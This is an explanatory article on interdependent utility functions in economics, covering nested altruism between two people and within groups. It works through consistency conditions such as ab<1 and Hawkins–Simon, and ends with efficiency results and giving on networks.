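# Interdependent Utility Functions and the Problem of Nested Altruism

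## How economists write concern for others into a utility function

An interdependent utility function is a formula for the preferences of someone who cares how other people fare. Economists use such functions to study support within families, bequests, charity, and envy, where the concern is negative. The textbook consumer wants only goods for herself. With an interdependent utility function, she may also care about what another person consumes, how well he is doing by his own standards, or the act of helping him. The problem is harder when two people care about each other. If Ann wants Ben to have what he wants, and part of what Ben wants is for Ann to have what she wants, then each set of preferences contains the other. This is nested altruism, and it is not obvious at first that such preferences make sense.

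### Utility, allocations and efficiency

A utility function gives a number to every outcome a person might face. In *The Economics of Altruism*, Friedman explains these numbers in terms of choice. A person offered two bundles of goods would pick the one with the higher utility for him.

Economists interpret utility numbers in two ways. On the ordinal interpretation, the numbers only rank the options, so scoring three meals 1, 2 and 3 means the same as scoring them 1, 2 and 300. On the cardinal interpretation, the sizes of the gaps matter too, so someone who scores the meals 1, 2 and 300 prefers the third to the second much more strongly than the second to the first. A ranking is enough for ordinary shopping decisions.

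An allocation is a complete list of who gets what. If Ann and Ben have $100 to divide, then $70 for her and $30 for him is one allocation. An allocation is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without someone else losing. Efficiency in this sense rules out waste, such as throwing $10 away, but has no bearing on fairness. If Ann and Ben each care only about their own money, every split that uses up the $100 is efficient, including the one that leaves Ben with nothing.

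### Private and overall utility

To model concern for others, economists need two numbers for each person. Ann's private utility, written v_A, measures how well her own life goes for her, leaving out her concern for Ben. Her overall utility, written U_A, includes that concern and is what her choices maximise. For someone who cares about nobody else, the two are the same.

Ann's private utility is hard to observe because she never stops caring about Ben. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) offers a way to observe something close to it, which the paper calls core preferences, the preferences a person would act on in isolation. In the cases the paper concentrates on, a person's choices reveal these preferences whenever the other person is indifferent. If Ben does not mind whether Ann spends her holiday by the sea or in the mountains, her choice reveals which she wants for herself.

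Overall utility describes what Ann pursues, not whether she enjoys it. If she gives up the holiday to pay for Ben's dental treatment, her overall utility is higher with the payment than without it. This means only that she chose to pay; she may be glad, resigned or rather cross about it. *The Limits to Altruism*, a survey that compares the approaches of several social sciences, traces much of the confusion about altruism to a failure to separate altruism as a label for observed behaviour from altruism as a theory of motivation. A utility function only describes behaviour unless someone adds a psychological claim to it. The formula therefore doesn't support the familiar remark that altruists are selfish because they too maximise their own utility. Ann's overall utility is "her own" in the sense that it guides her choices, and Ben's welfare is part of it.

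### Four things Ann might care about

*A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker 1974), which led to much of the later work, contains all four standard ways to write Ann's concern, though it gives some of them only a few lines. The versions below add the concern as a final term, which is the simplest case.

Ann may care about Ben's consumption, or some part of it. Writing x_B for the amount of some good that he consumes and f for the value she puts on it,

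U_A = v_A + f(x_B).

She may care about how well his own life goes for him:

U_A = v_A + a·v_B.

The number a is her concern weight. At a = 0 she is indifferent to Ben, and at a = 1 his private utility matters to her as much as her own.

She may care about his overall utility, which includes whatever he cares about beyond himself:

U_A = v_A + a·U_B.

Or she may care about the size of her own gift, g, whatever it does for him:

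U_A = v_A + w(g).

Economists later gave the name warm glow to satisfaction of this last sort.

### Cash or vegetables

A simple choice shows that these four formulas describe different kinds of concern for others. Ben lives on $100 a week and spends a tenth of whatever he has on vegetables. (The private utility v_B = 0.1 ln(vegetables) + 0.9 ln(everything else), with both amounts in dollars, produces this behaviour.) Ann has decided to spend $20 on him, either by giving him cash or by sending a $20 box of vegetables, which he can neither sell nor give away. Her own consumption is the same either way.

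With the cash, Ben has $120 and buys $12 of vegetables and $108 of other things. With the box, he has $20 of vegetables and $100 for everything else. He prefers the cash because he could buy the same vegetables with it but would choose to buy fewer. If Ann cares about how many vegetables Ben eats, she sends the box. If she cares about his private utility, she gives cash. She also gives cash if she cares about his overall utility, because Ben so far has nobody else to care about. If she cares only about the size of the gift, she is indifferent, because both gifts are worth $20.

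None of this is visible unless the box is fairly large. If Ann had sent a $10 box, Ben would have cut his own spending on vegetables from $10 to $1 and ended up with $11 of them, the same amount he would have bought if she had given him $10 in cash. Becker makes the general point that an earmarked gift has the same effect as money as long as the recipient still buys some of the good himself. In his example, the good takes up 20 percent of the recipient's resources, and spending on it rises by 2 percent when those resources rise by 1 percent. The recipient then withdraws 60 cents of his own spending for every dollar earmarked, compared with 90 cents for Ben.

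Separating private from overall utility takes one more person. Suppose Ben has a brother with the same tastes and the same $100 a week, and Ben values his brother's private utility as much as his own. Ben now passes on $10 of a $20 cash gift. If he gets the box instead, he passes on only about $5, out of the money he no longer spends on vegetables. Ben's private utility is slightly higher with the box (v_B is 4.40, against 4.38 with cash) because he keeps more of the gift. But he prefers the cash, which gives him higher overall utility (U_B is 8.75, against 8.73 with the box) because he wants to help his brother. Ann therefore switches to vegetables if she cares about Ben's private utility, but not if she cares about his overall utility.

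| What Ann cares about | Ben cares only about himself | Ben also cares about his brother |
|---|---|---|
| How many vegetables Ben eats | Box | Box |
| Ben's private utility | Cash | Box |
| Ben's overall utility | Cash | Cash |
| The size of her gift | Either | Either |

A rise in Ben's pay would further distinguish concern for how he fares from concern for the gift itself, because only the first gives Ann a reason to cut her gift when he needs it less. Becker uses this difference to argue against treating a donation as just another good that the donor buys.

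### Why the sizes of the numbers start to matter

When Ann's utility includes Ben's, a ranking of Ben's outcomes may no longer be enough to predict what Ann will do. Suppose she can give Ben nothing, $20 or $40, and her private utility in the three cases is 10, 9 and 8. Her concern weight on his private utility is 0.4. If Ben's private utility is 0, 4 and 6, her totals are 10, 10.6 and 10.4, and she gives $20. If his private utility is instead 0, 4 and 12, his ranking is the same, but her totals become 10, 10.6 and 12.8, and she gives $40.

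Adjusting the concern weight can repair this only in some cases. If Ben's numbers all double, halving the weight undoes the change. But with Ben's numbers at 0, 4 and 12, Ann prefers giving $20 to giving nothing only if her weight is at least 0.25, and prefers giving $20 to giving $40 only if it is at most 0.125, so no concern weight would lead her to give $20.

Dziewulski and Woźny regard this as a serious defect, because choices reveal Ben's ranking but not the spacing of his numbers. They build their own theory on rankings alone, and describe an altruist by a rule that converts another person's ranking into the altruist's own. Most of the literature accepts cardinal utility because it gives formulas that are easy to work with. The problem is limited, though, because some changes of scale leave everyone's preferences over allocations the same if everyone's formula changes to match. Bergstrom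 (1999) identifies these changes in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*.

### From Edgeworth to the 1970s

The oldest of these formulas comes from a footnote in Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth was studying bargains between two self-interested people, X and Y, with utilities P and Π. He then supposed that they had some sympathy for each other, and suggested that X, in a calm moment, would aim to maximise P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". This is the same formula as v_A + a·v_B. He meant it to cover people between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian, for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". He did not worry about the spacing of the utility numbers, because he took it as an axiom that pleasure is measurable and that one person's pleasures can be equated with another's.

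In the same footnote, Edgeworth claimed that as sympathy grows, the contract curve shrinks towards the single point at which total utility is greatest. He had defined this curve as the set of bargains that X and Y cannot both improve on, which economists now call Pareto efficient.

Ann and Ben have $100 to divide. Each one's private utility is the square root of the money he or she receives, and each places a concern weight of 0.5 on the other's private utility. Ann's favourite split is then $80 for herself and $20 for Ben, and Ben's favourite is the reverse. If Ann had all $100, both would want to move money to Ben, so that split is inefficient, although it would be efficient if they were egoists. Only the splits from 80/20 to 20/80 are efficient. At a concern weight of 0.9, the efficient range narrows to about 55/45 to 45/55, and at a weight of 1 both prefer 50/50.

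The footnote had little influence for decades. According to Becker, Pigou, Fisher and Pantaleoni included other people's attributes in utility functions around 1900 but did nothing with them. Nineteenth-century writers had been more interested. Jeremy Bentham included the pleasures of benevolence in his list of basic pleasures, but Becker says such motives disappeared from view as the theory of consumer demand became more rigorous.

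Dziewulski and Woźny date the arrival of altruism in formal economic analysis to the 1970s, which seems fair apart from an earlier footnote. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, asked how a group of people who care about one another could reach an efficient distribution of income. David Collard returned to Edgeworth's propositions on altruism in 1975. Becker's paper, published between those two, was the broadest in scope. Its central idea is that someone who gives to another person is in effect choosing how to divide their combined income between the two of them. Becker used this idea to derive predictions about families and charity, including the claim that one generous parent can induce even a selfish child to act in the family's interest.

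### Three questions

The formula that includes the other person's overall utility best fits the ordinary idea of wanting for someone what he wants for himself, but it also causes the most trouble. When Ann and Ben both care in this way, U_A = v_A + a·U_B and U_B = v_B + b·U_A, where b is Ben's concern weight for Ann. Computing Ann's overall utility requires Ben's, which requires Ann's, and so on. Becker mentions a frequent complaint that a small gain to either person would then keep raising each one's utility in turn until both became infinite, and he answers that this need not happen if the concern is weak enough. This raises the question of which concern weights, if any, give the system a solution.

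Another difficulty is that adding up people's overall utilities may count the same benefit twice. Suppose Ben's private utility rises by 10, Ann's concern weight is 0.5, and Ben has no concern for her. Ann's overall utility rises by 5, so the sum of overall utilities rises by 15, although the sum of private utilities rises by only 10. Ann's 5 may be a real benefit to her that belongs in the total, or it may be part of Ben's benefit counted again.

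Another question is whether caring about one another leads people to good outcomes once they act on it. If Ann and a friend are both fond of Ben, a gift to him from either one also benefits the other, as Bergstrom pointed out in 1970. Each therefore has some reason to wait for the other to pay. Becker's example of a generous parent is more hopeful.

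## Two people who care about each other's utility

Becker's answer to the complaint about infinite utilities was that concern has only to be weak enough. With two people and additive concern, a few lines of algebra settle how weak that is. Ann's and Ben's overall utilities are

U_A = v_A + a·U_B

U_B = v_B + b·U_A

### Solving the equations

These are two equations in two unknowns. Putting the second into the first gives

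U_A = v_A + a·(v_B + b·U_A) = v_A + a·v_B + ab·U_A.

Moving the last term to the left leaves (1 − ab)·U_A = v_A + a·v_B, and so

U_A = (v_A + a·v_B) / (1 − ab).

Ben's solution is the same with the letters swapped. The division is possible whenever ab is not 1, and the derivation involves no infinite regress.

The regress appears when one follows a single benefit from person to person. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, borrow an example from Bell and Keeney in which a couple have dinner together and each enjoys the other's enjoyment. Suppose both concern weights are 0.5 and the meal adds 12 to Ann's private utility. Ben's pleasure for her raises his overall utility by 6, which raises Ann's by 3, which raises Ben's by another 1.5, and so on without end. Ann's gains are 12, 3, 0.75 and so on, each a quarter of the one before. If S is their sum,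 the terms after the first add up to S/4, so S = 12 + S/4 and S = 16. Ben's gains of 6, 1.5, 0.375 and so on add up to 8.

In general, each trip from Ann to Ben and back multiplies a benefit by ab. Ann's overall utility is therefore

U_A = (v_A + a·v_B)·(1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …).

When ab lies between −1 and 1, the second bracket adds up to 1/(1 − ab), which gives the same formula as substitution did. With both weights at 0.5 it becomes

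U_A = 4/3·v_A + 2/3·v_B.

The numbers 4/3 and 2/3 are Ann's effective weights, the weights she places on the two private utilities once all the indirect concern is included.

### The same choices on a larger scale

Ann's effective weights are still in the ratio 1 to 0.5. She would make the same choices if she cared only about Ben's private utility, with U_A = v_A + 0.5·v_B. In both cases she gives up a unit of her own private utility only if Ben gains more than two. Nesting multiplies her whole formula by 4/3, and multiplying every option's score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. Ben's weight b affects only the multiplier, so Ann makes the same trade-offs between her private utility and his however much he cares about her.

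With two people and linear concern, using private utilities leads to the same decisions as using overall utilities. Bell and Keeney advise letting only private utilities into the formula, to avoid the regress. Simon and colleagues prefer overall utilities because these capture more fully what the other person wants, and because people may find it more natural to judge how well someone is doing altogether.

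Stopping the regress partway causes more problems. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) describes a construction by Paul Samuelson in which a person's first-level utility covers only her own consumption. Her second-level utility adds other people's first-level utilities, her third-level utility depends on their second-level ones, and so on. With weights of 0.5, Ann's levels are as follows.

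| Level | Weight on v_A | Weight on v_B | Ben's weight divided by Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.313 | 0.625 | 0.476 |
| No last level | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

At every odd level, Ann's own benefit has come back to her through Ben one more time than Ben's has come back to him through her, so she looks more selfish than she is. Samuelson did not take the levels to their limit, because he reasoned that if they converge, each person's utility depends on everyone's first-level utilities anyway. Ray and Vohra go straight to the limit, where each person's idea of the other's utility is accurate.

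The result about choices depends on concern being linear. Suppose Ann's concern for Ben weakens as he does better, so that U_A = v_A + √U_B, and let v_A be 7 and v_B be 4. If Ben has no concern for Ann, his overall utility is 4, and she values a small gain to him about 0.25 times as much as the same gain to herself. If he cares about her with a weight of 0.5, the two equations hold at U_A = 10 and U_B = 9, and she values that gain to him only about 0.17 times as much as her own. Ben's concern for Ann raises his overall utility, which makes her less willing to give things up for him.

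### When the product of the weights reaches 1

When a = b = 1, substitution gives U_A = v_A + v_B + U_A. U_A cancels, leaving 0 = v_A + v_B. Unless v_A and v_B happen to sum to zero, there is no solution, and if they do, any value of U_A works. Ray and Vohra cite an even simpler case from David Pearce's 1983 work, in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. This case has no solution because two numbers can't each be 1 greater than the other.

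The condition applies to the product of the weights, so one weight can be large. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example with Romeo and Juliet in which one lover's concern weight is 2 and the other's is 1/4. The product is 1/2, and the more devoted lover has an effective weight of 2 on their own private utility and 4 on the other's.

Above 1 the division works again, but the results are absurd. With a = b = 2,

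U_A = −(v_A + 2·v_B)/3.

If Ann's private utility rises by 3, her overall utility falls by 1 and Ben's falls by 2. These numbers satisfy both equations (−1 = 3 + 2·(−2), and −2 = 0 + 2·(−1)), but an Ann who acted on them would destroy her own money and Ben's. Pearce, in a passage that Ray and Vohra quote, compared the algebra with the regress in which each person reacts to the other's loss. If Ann loses one unit, Ben loses 2, so Ann loses another 4, and the losses keep growing. No plausible process of adjustment turns these losses into a gain.

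For two people with positive concern, then, "weak enough" means that ab is less than 1. (A larger group needs a condition on everybody's weights together.) Simon and colleagues build in a safeguard by making each person's two weights add up to 1:

U_A = α·v_A + (1 − α)·U_B,

with a formula of the same kind for Ben. Neither of them can then put more than 1 on the other's overall utility, and Simon and colleagues doubt that anyone would report a larger weight in practice. The safeguard excludes less than one might expect. The lovers with weights of 2 and 1/4 would make exactly the same choices if they put weights of 5/6 and 3/5 on each other's overall utility and the remainder on their own private utility.

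### Two perfect altruists

We might define a perfect altruist as someone who counts another person's good as equal to her own. If that good is private utility, Ann and Ben can both be perfect altruists. Each then has the overall utility v_A + v_B, which is well defined for any v_A and v_B. If the good is overall utility, only one of them can be a perfect altruist, because if both were, we would have the case a = b = 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, Ann's overall utility is 2·(v_A + v_B), which gives equal weight to her private utility and Ben's.

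Perfect altruism between two people is coherent, although this way of writing their preferences fails when each puts a weight of 1 on the other's utility. When both weights are 0.9, Ann's effective weights are about 5.3 on herself and 4.7 on Ben. At 0.99, they are about 50.3 and 49.7. As the weights approach 1, the effective weights grow without bound, but the trade-off between Ann and Ben approaches 1 to 1. The sum v_A + v_B represents these limiting preferences.

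A stricter ideal does cause a problem. Suppose each person wants only for the other to have what he or she wants, so that α is zero for both. The formulas become U_A = U_B and U_B = U_A, which, as Simon and colleagues point out, provide no information about how well off either person is. Two people choosing a restaurant have the same problem if each wants only to go where the other wants to go.

A small amount of self-interest is enough to solve the problem. If Ann and Ben each put a weight of 0.1 on their own private utility and 0.9 on the other's overall utility, Ann's effective weights are about 0.53 on her own dinner and 0.47 on Ben's. Her own dinner gets slightly more weight because Ben mostly wants her to have what she wants. Simon and colleagues show that, as long as Ann and Ben each keep some self-interest, their overall utilities are identical only if their private ones are, so they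 can still value the same restaurant differently.

### One situation, two moods

Once concern is non-linear, the equations can have more than one solution. An example that Ray and Vohra take from the economists Vasquez and Weretka fixes what both people do and supposes that

U_A = √U_B and U_B = √U_A.

Both equations hold when both utilities are 0 and when both are 1. Two people who love each other could therefore be happy together or unhappy together in the same circumstances. This makes it hard to use the equations to predict choices. If a holiday by the sea could give Ann either of two levels of overall utility, and a holiday in the mountains would give her a level between them, she cannot rank the two holidays.

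Simon and colleagues have a test for non-linear formulas. It measures, at a given solution, how much a small rise in each person's overall utility adds to the other's. If the product of these two slopes is anything other than 1, then close to that solution each overall utility is a single function of the private ones. In the square-root example, both slopes are 0.5 at the happy solution, so the product is 0.25 and the test is passed. But the result holds only near the solution tested, so it does not cover the unhappy one. The test also allows a = b = 2, where the product is 4. They note that also requiring the product not to exceed 1 would exclude such cases.

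### Echoes or consistency

These equations can be read in two ways. On one reading, they describe feelings that pass back and forth over time. Bergstrom's 1989 puzzle *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* gives Romeo and Juliet "abdominal hedonimeters" and flimsy clothing, presumably so that each can read the other's level of pleasure. Vasquez and Weretka's *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* more soberly models affective empathy, the automatic spread of emotion from one person to another.

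On the other reading, the equations state a condition that both utilities must meet together, rather than a process that unfolds over time. Heifetz and colleagues call a set of actions and utilities consistent when each person's utility equals the value their formula gives for the other's actual utility. Simon and colleagues compare this approach to finding an equilibrium of a game directly, without working through each player's reaction to each reaction.

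As long as ab lies between −1 and 1, the echoes die away and leave Ann and Ben at the consistent numbers. A case with some ill will in it separates the two readings. Let Ann be devoted to Ben (a = 2) while Ben resents her good fortune (b = −1). The product is −2, and the solution is

U_A = (v_A + 2·v_B)/3 and U_B = (v_B − v_A)/3.

The signs of the solution are all sensible. If Ann's private utility rises by 3, her overall utility rises by 1 and Ben's falls by 1. But if we trace the effects one step at a time, Ann's gain of 3 lowers Ben's utility by 3, which lowers Ann's by 6, which raises Ben's by 6, which raises Ann's by 12. The swings keep growing and never settle on the solution.

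On the echo reading, these two people have no stable level of utility. On the consistency reading they do, but the divergence shows how fragile it is. Heifetz and colleagues describe this fragility in terms of misperception. If Ann slightly overestimates how well Ben is doing, she misjudges her own overall utility, Ben then misjudges his, and in this example the error doubles on every round trip. In their analysis, ab < 1 is enough to give a unique solution with the right signs, but repeated reassessment returns to that solution only if ab is also greater than −1.

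Neither reading gives a sensible answer for a = b = 2 without a further assumption. If consistency is the only requirement, the absurd solution counts, since it satisfies both equations. The echo reading implies infinite joy or misery, which nobody has ever felt. One remedy, which Ray and Vohra attribute to Vasquez and Weretka, is to put bounds on utility. Suppose that both private utilities are 1 and that no overall utility can go above 10 or below −10. Then there are three solutions, with Ann and Ben both at 10, both at −10 or both at −1.

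The solution at −1, which was absurd before, makes sense here as a tipping point. If both start in a mood above −1, their feelings spiral up to 10, and if both start below it, they spiral down to −10. If both private utilities rise to 2, the tipping point drops to −2, so they can recover from a worse mood. One would expect higher private utilities to lower the tipping point, though it would be absurd for them to lower utility itself. The drawback of the bounds is that Ann and Ben's circumstances no longer determine how well off they are.

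Ray and Vohra call a situation coherent if it has a unique solution and no explosions, and they assume coherence in the situations they study. They allow that in real life, even people who truly respond to each other's utility may have several solutions or none. Whether the consistency reading or the echo reading is right depends on what overall utility measures. If it only describes what Ann would choose, there are no feelings to echo, and consistency is the natural reading. The echo reading needs the further psychological claim that one person's pleasure produces pleasure in the other at a steady rate.

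### The units of Ben's utility

The size of a concern weight depends on the units of utility, so a weight of 2 is not necessarily extreme. If all of Ben's utility numbers double, Ann's weight for him must halve and his weight for her must double, which leaves the product ab unchanged. With a suitable choice of units, the lovers with weights of 2 and 1/4 could each have a weight of about 0.71. The condition ab < 1 therefore describes the pair regardless of units, while whether Ann's weight is below 1 depends partly on the units chosen.

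Rescaling v_B without adjusting the weights changes Ann's preferences. With a = b = 0.5, doubling the scale of v_B raises her effective weight on Ben from 2/3 to 4/3, the same as her weight on herself. This makes her a perfect altruist in the model, even though neither person has changed.

In Remark 1, Dziewulski and Woźny illustrate the problem with a parent choosing between two options, 0 and 1. The child prefers option 0. The parent scores each option by adding its label to the child's utility from it. If the child's utility from option 0 is 0, that option scores 0. If the child's utility from option 1 is −1/2, option 1 scores 1/2 and the parent picks it against the child's wishes. If the child's utility from option 1 is −2, it scores −1 and the parent picks option 0. Dziewulski and Woźny conclude that the formula chosen for the child's utility matters as much as the one chosen for the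 parent's concern. A modeller could adopt a fixed rule for turning rankings into numbers, such as scoring each option by how many others the child likes no better, but the two add that any such rule affects the parent's preferences.

Their objection to cardinal utility is sound if the only evidence about Ben is how he ranks his own options. Simon and colleagues use another kind of evidence, the trade-offs each person would accept between their own outcomes and the other's. If Ann would give up as much to raise Ben's weekly budget from $20 to $40 as from $40 to $80, she considers the two increases equal improvements for him. Judgements like this determine the spacing of the utility numbers as well as their order, if her trade-offs fit an additive formula.

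Simon and colleagues also require that Ann and Ben agree about which improvements are equal, so that both their formulas contain the same v_B. People who know each other well might come close to this, but they could still differ. Ben may feel that $40 is halfway between $20 and $80, while Ann, who has never had to live on $20, would put the halfway point at $50. Then no constant weight on Ben's utility will reproduce the choices she makes on his behalf.

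## Concern that spreads through a group

With linear concern and only two people, Ann makes the same choices whether she cares about Ben's private utility or his overall utility. A third person breaks this equivalence. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's overall utility, Ben puts 0.5 on that of his friend Cat, and Cat cares only about herself. Then U_C = v_C and U_B = v_B + 0.5·v_C, so

U_A = v_A + 0.5·v_B + 0.25·v_C.

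Ann has acquired a weight of 0.25 on Cat. If she cared only about Ben's private utility, her weight on Cat would be zero.

Ann may not know that Cat exists. Heifetz and colleagues use a similar example to argue that effective weights can misrepresent how a person thinks, because the weights imply that Ann traces Cat's fortunes through Ben. She only needs to notice how Ben is doing. If she can offer him one of two jobs that suit him equally well, and one of them would also help Cat, he will prefer that one, and Ann will offer it even if she has no idea why he prefers it.

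### The concern matrix

The equations for a group of any size fit on one line. Write everyone's concern weights in a table A, with a row for each person who cares, a column for each person they might care about, and zeros on the diagonal. Let U and v list everybody's overall and private utilities. Then

U = v + AU, and so U = (I − A)⁻¹v,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of the inverse contains one person's effective weights.

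When concern is weak enough, the inverse is the sum of an infinite series:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

The first term is each person's weight on their own private utility. A adds direct concern, and A² adds concern that passes through one go-between. Ann's entry for Cat in A² is the sum, over all possible go-betweens, of Ann's weight on the go-between times the go-between's weight on Cat. A³ adds concern that passes through two go-betweens, and so on. In the chain from Ann to Cat, the series stops at A² because Cat cares about nobody else.

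### Three friends

Now suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends, and that each puts a weight of 0.25 on the overall utility of each of the others. Solving the equations gives

U_A = 1.2·v_A + 0.4·v_B + 0.4·v_C.

Ann values a gain to Ben a third as much as the same gain to herself. If she cared only about her friends' private utilities, she would value it a quarter as much. So if she could raise Ben's private utility by 10 by giving up 3 of her own, she would do it in the first case and refuse in the second.

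The extra concern comes from routes through Cat. Ann's effective weight on Ben, divided by her effective weight on herself, equals the total strength of the routes by which concern can travel from Ann to Ben without returning to Ann. Routes that do return to her raise both weights in the same proportion, so they don't affect the ratio. With two people, the direct route is the only one, so the ratio was Ann's concern weight. With three, the direct route contributes 0.25, the route through Cat contributes 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, and longer routes that go back and forth between Ben and Cat bring the total to 1/3.

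The effect grows with the size of the group. In the table, everyone puts 0.25 on the overall utility of everyone else.

| People in the group | Effective weight on oneself | Effective weight on each other person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1/2 |
| 5 | no solution | no solution | – |

The equations break down for the group of five even though the product of the weights in any pair is only 1/16, below the limit of 1 for two people. Each person's weights on the four others add up to 1, which has the same effect as two people each putting a weight of 1 on the other.

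### How much concern a group can sustain

If no weight is negative, the series converges whenever each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1, because each further round of concern adds less than the one before. But this test depends on the units of utility. The lovers with weights of 2 and 1/4 fail it, even though their equations have a sensible solution.

The dominant-diagonal condition that Bergstrom brought to the problem allows for the units. As Shinotsuka (2001), in *Interdependent Utility Functions in an Intergenerational Context*, writes it, there must be positive numbers d, one for each person, such that for every person i in a finite group

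d_i > Σ_j a_ij·d_j.

The numbers d set the units in which we measure each person's utility. If person i's unit has size d_i, the weight a_ij becomes a_ij·d_j/d_i, and the condition requires each person's new weights to add up to less than 1. For the lovers, d = 3 and d = 1 work, since their weights become 2/3 and 3/4. No choice of units works for the group of five. The condition's name refers to the matrix I − A. After rescaling, the 1 on the diagonal is larger than the combined size of the other entries in its row.

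The equations in *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence* (Hori, 2001) are the same as those of a Leontief system, a model of industries that use one another's products. Hori points this out in a Japanese version of the paper, *利他性と効用相互依存*. If making a ton of coal takes more than a ton of coal, including the coal used to make the steel and machines it requires, the industries have none left for anyone else. The Hawkins–Simon condition rules this out by requiring a positive determinant for I − A and for the part of it that covers each smaller group. (For a pair, the determinant is 1 − ab.) Hori proves that with linear, non-negative concern, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a solution in which nobody's gain lowers anybody's overall utility. It is equivalent to the dominant-diagonal condition, and to the largest eigenvalue of A being below 1. That eigenvalue, 0.5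 for the three friends, is the factor by which each round of concern eventually multiplies a benefit.

### Different tables, same preferences

Bergstrom also identified which changes to a system of utility functions leave everyone's preferences over allocations unchanged. With linear concern, these are the same changes of units as in the two-person case. They alter individual weights, but not the product of the weights around any closed loop, such as Ann to Ben to Cat and back to Ann. If we hold the units of private utility fixed, two different concern matrices always give at least one person different preferences.

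The reverse problem is to start from people's weights on private utilities and ask whether concern for overall utilities could have produced them, which it often could not. Suppose Ann puts 0.5 on Ben's private utility and nothing on Cat's, while Ben puts 0.5 on Cat's. To describe Ann in terms of overall utilities, we would have to give her a weight of 0.5 on Ben's and −0.25 on Cat's, as if she wished Cat harm, to cancel the concern that reaches Cat through Ben. Hori gives the exact condition that a table of effective weights must meet to come from non-negative nested concern, and the weights in this example do not meet it.

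Hori allows concern to weaken or strengthen as people do better. Each person's overall utility can be any smooth function that rises with their own consumption and never falls when someone else's overall utility rises. The system has exactly one solution if a fixed table of weights satisfies the Hawkins–Simon condition and nobody's marginal concern for another person ever exceeds the corresponding weight in the table.

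Without a fixed ceiling below 1, the equations can lack a solution even if concern never reaches 1. Heifetz and colleagues construct a couple in which each partner's concern for the other stays below 1 but approaches it as the other becomes happier. The couple's equations have a solution for every pair of actions except the one in which both do what is best for themselves, where utility would have to be infinite.

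### Acting on concern

In the models discussed so far, people don't choose actions. Ray and Vohra let each person choose one, and assume that other people's actions affect her only through those people's own utilities. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only her own action. They prove that every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, whether people love one another, hate one another or do some of each.

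With linear goodwill, Ben's action matters to Ann only through his utility, so whatever is best for Ben is also best for everyone who is fond of him. People therefore don't need to coordinate when each does what is best for their own private utility.

The result is more surprising when people wish each other ill, because each then benefits from the other's loss. Suppose Ann and Ben each put a weight of −0.5 on the other's overall utility. If both give up 3 units of private utility, each enjoys the other's loss but still ends up 2 units worse off overall.

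Ray and Vohra's theorem requires that the situation be coherent, that every smaller group remain coherent when everyone else's utilities are held fixed, and that each person's utility vary continuously with the others'. Without these assumptions, the theorem would wrongly cover the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest reach an outcome that both like less than cooperation. Ray and Vohra show that this game can be rewritten so that each player's payoff depends only on her own action and the other's payoff, but the rewritten version always violates coherence or continuity.

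Heifetz and colleagues reach the same conclusion about efficiency from a different condition, which they called non-explosive mutual affection in 2023 and renamed non-reinforcing mutual affection in their 2026 revision. It applies the determinant test from the Hawkins–Simon condition to each person's concern at the margin, but allows negative weights. Whatever mistakes people make about one another's utility, there must be at least one person whose actual utility doesn't confirm the mistake. If everyone overestimates how happy everyone else is, for example, someone must turn out less happy than the others supposed.

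They prove that, under this condition and with smooth utility functions, each set of actions has at most one consistent set of utilities, and any equilibrium is efficient even if some other sets of actions have no consistent utilities. They point out that Ray and Vohra's assumptions exclude the lovers with weights of 2 and 1/4. This exclusion matters little because a change of units brings both weights below 1. It is more important that the new condition covers cases like the devoted Ann and resentful Ben of the previous section, with weights of 2 and −1, which no change of units can bring within Ray and Vohra's bounds.

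Vasquez and Weretka study a broader class of games, in which other players' actions can matter directly as well as through their utilities. They do not require a unique solution, and their results are weaker. They prove that an equilibrium always exists and that the number of equilibria is finite except in knife-edge cases.

The efficiency theorems do not cover gifts. When Ann gives Ben $20, she changes his private utility directly, and Ray and Vohra's argument works only if she cannot do this.

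### Gifts on a network

A group in which everyone can give to everyone else may never settle on who gives what. Suppose Ann and Ben share $100, each has a private utility equal to the logarithm of their own consumption, and each cares twice as much about the other as about themselves. Each wants to keep only about $33, so under any division at least one of them wants to give more, and each can pay for new gifts with the gifts just received. Hori proves that such endless giving cannot happen when the preferences come from non-negative nested concern, provided that everyone likes an average of two allocations at least as much as the worse of the two.

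*Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2016) works out how much people give one another in a fixed network. Each person has an income, can give to anyone, and treats other people's gifts as fixed. Nobody values another person's private utility as much as their own. If Ann gives to Ben, she stops when another dollar would be worth as much to her in her own hands as in his. With logarithmic private utility and a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility, she stops when he has half as much as she has.

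In the earlier chain, Ann cares about Ben and Ben cares about Cat. For now, we assume that this concern covers only the next person's private utility. Ann earns $700 and the others earn nothing. In equilibrium Ann consumes $400, Ben $200 and Cat $100. Ann gives Ben $300, and he passes on $100 to Cat.

Suppose Ann also cares directly about Cat. Ben already keeps Cat at a quarter of Ann's consumption, so if Ann's weight on Cat is 0.2, she has no reason to give Cat anything. If it is 0.3, she gives to Cat directly, and Ben gives Cat nothing. Bourlès and colleagues prove the general result that money travels along the strongest chain of concern, where a chain's strength is the product of its weights. Their proof treats −ln(weight) as the length of a link, so the strongest chain is the shortest route. Without intending to, the givers behave as if they were jointly maximising a single function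 that rewards a more even distribution and subtracts each gift multiplied by the length of its link.

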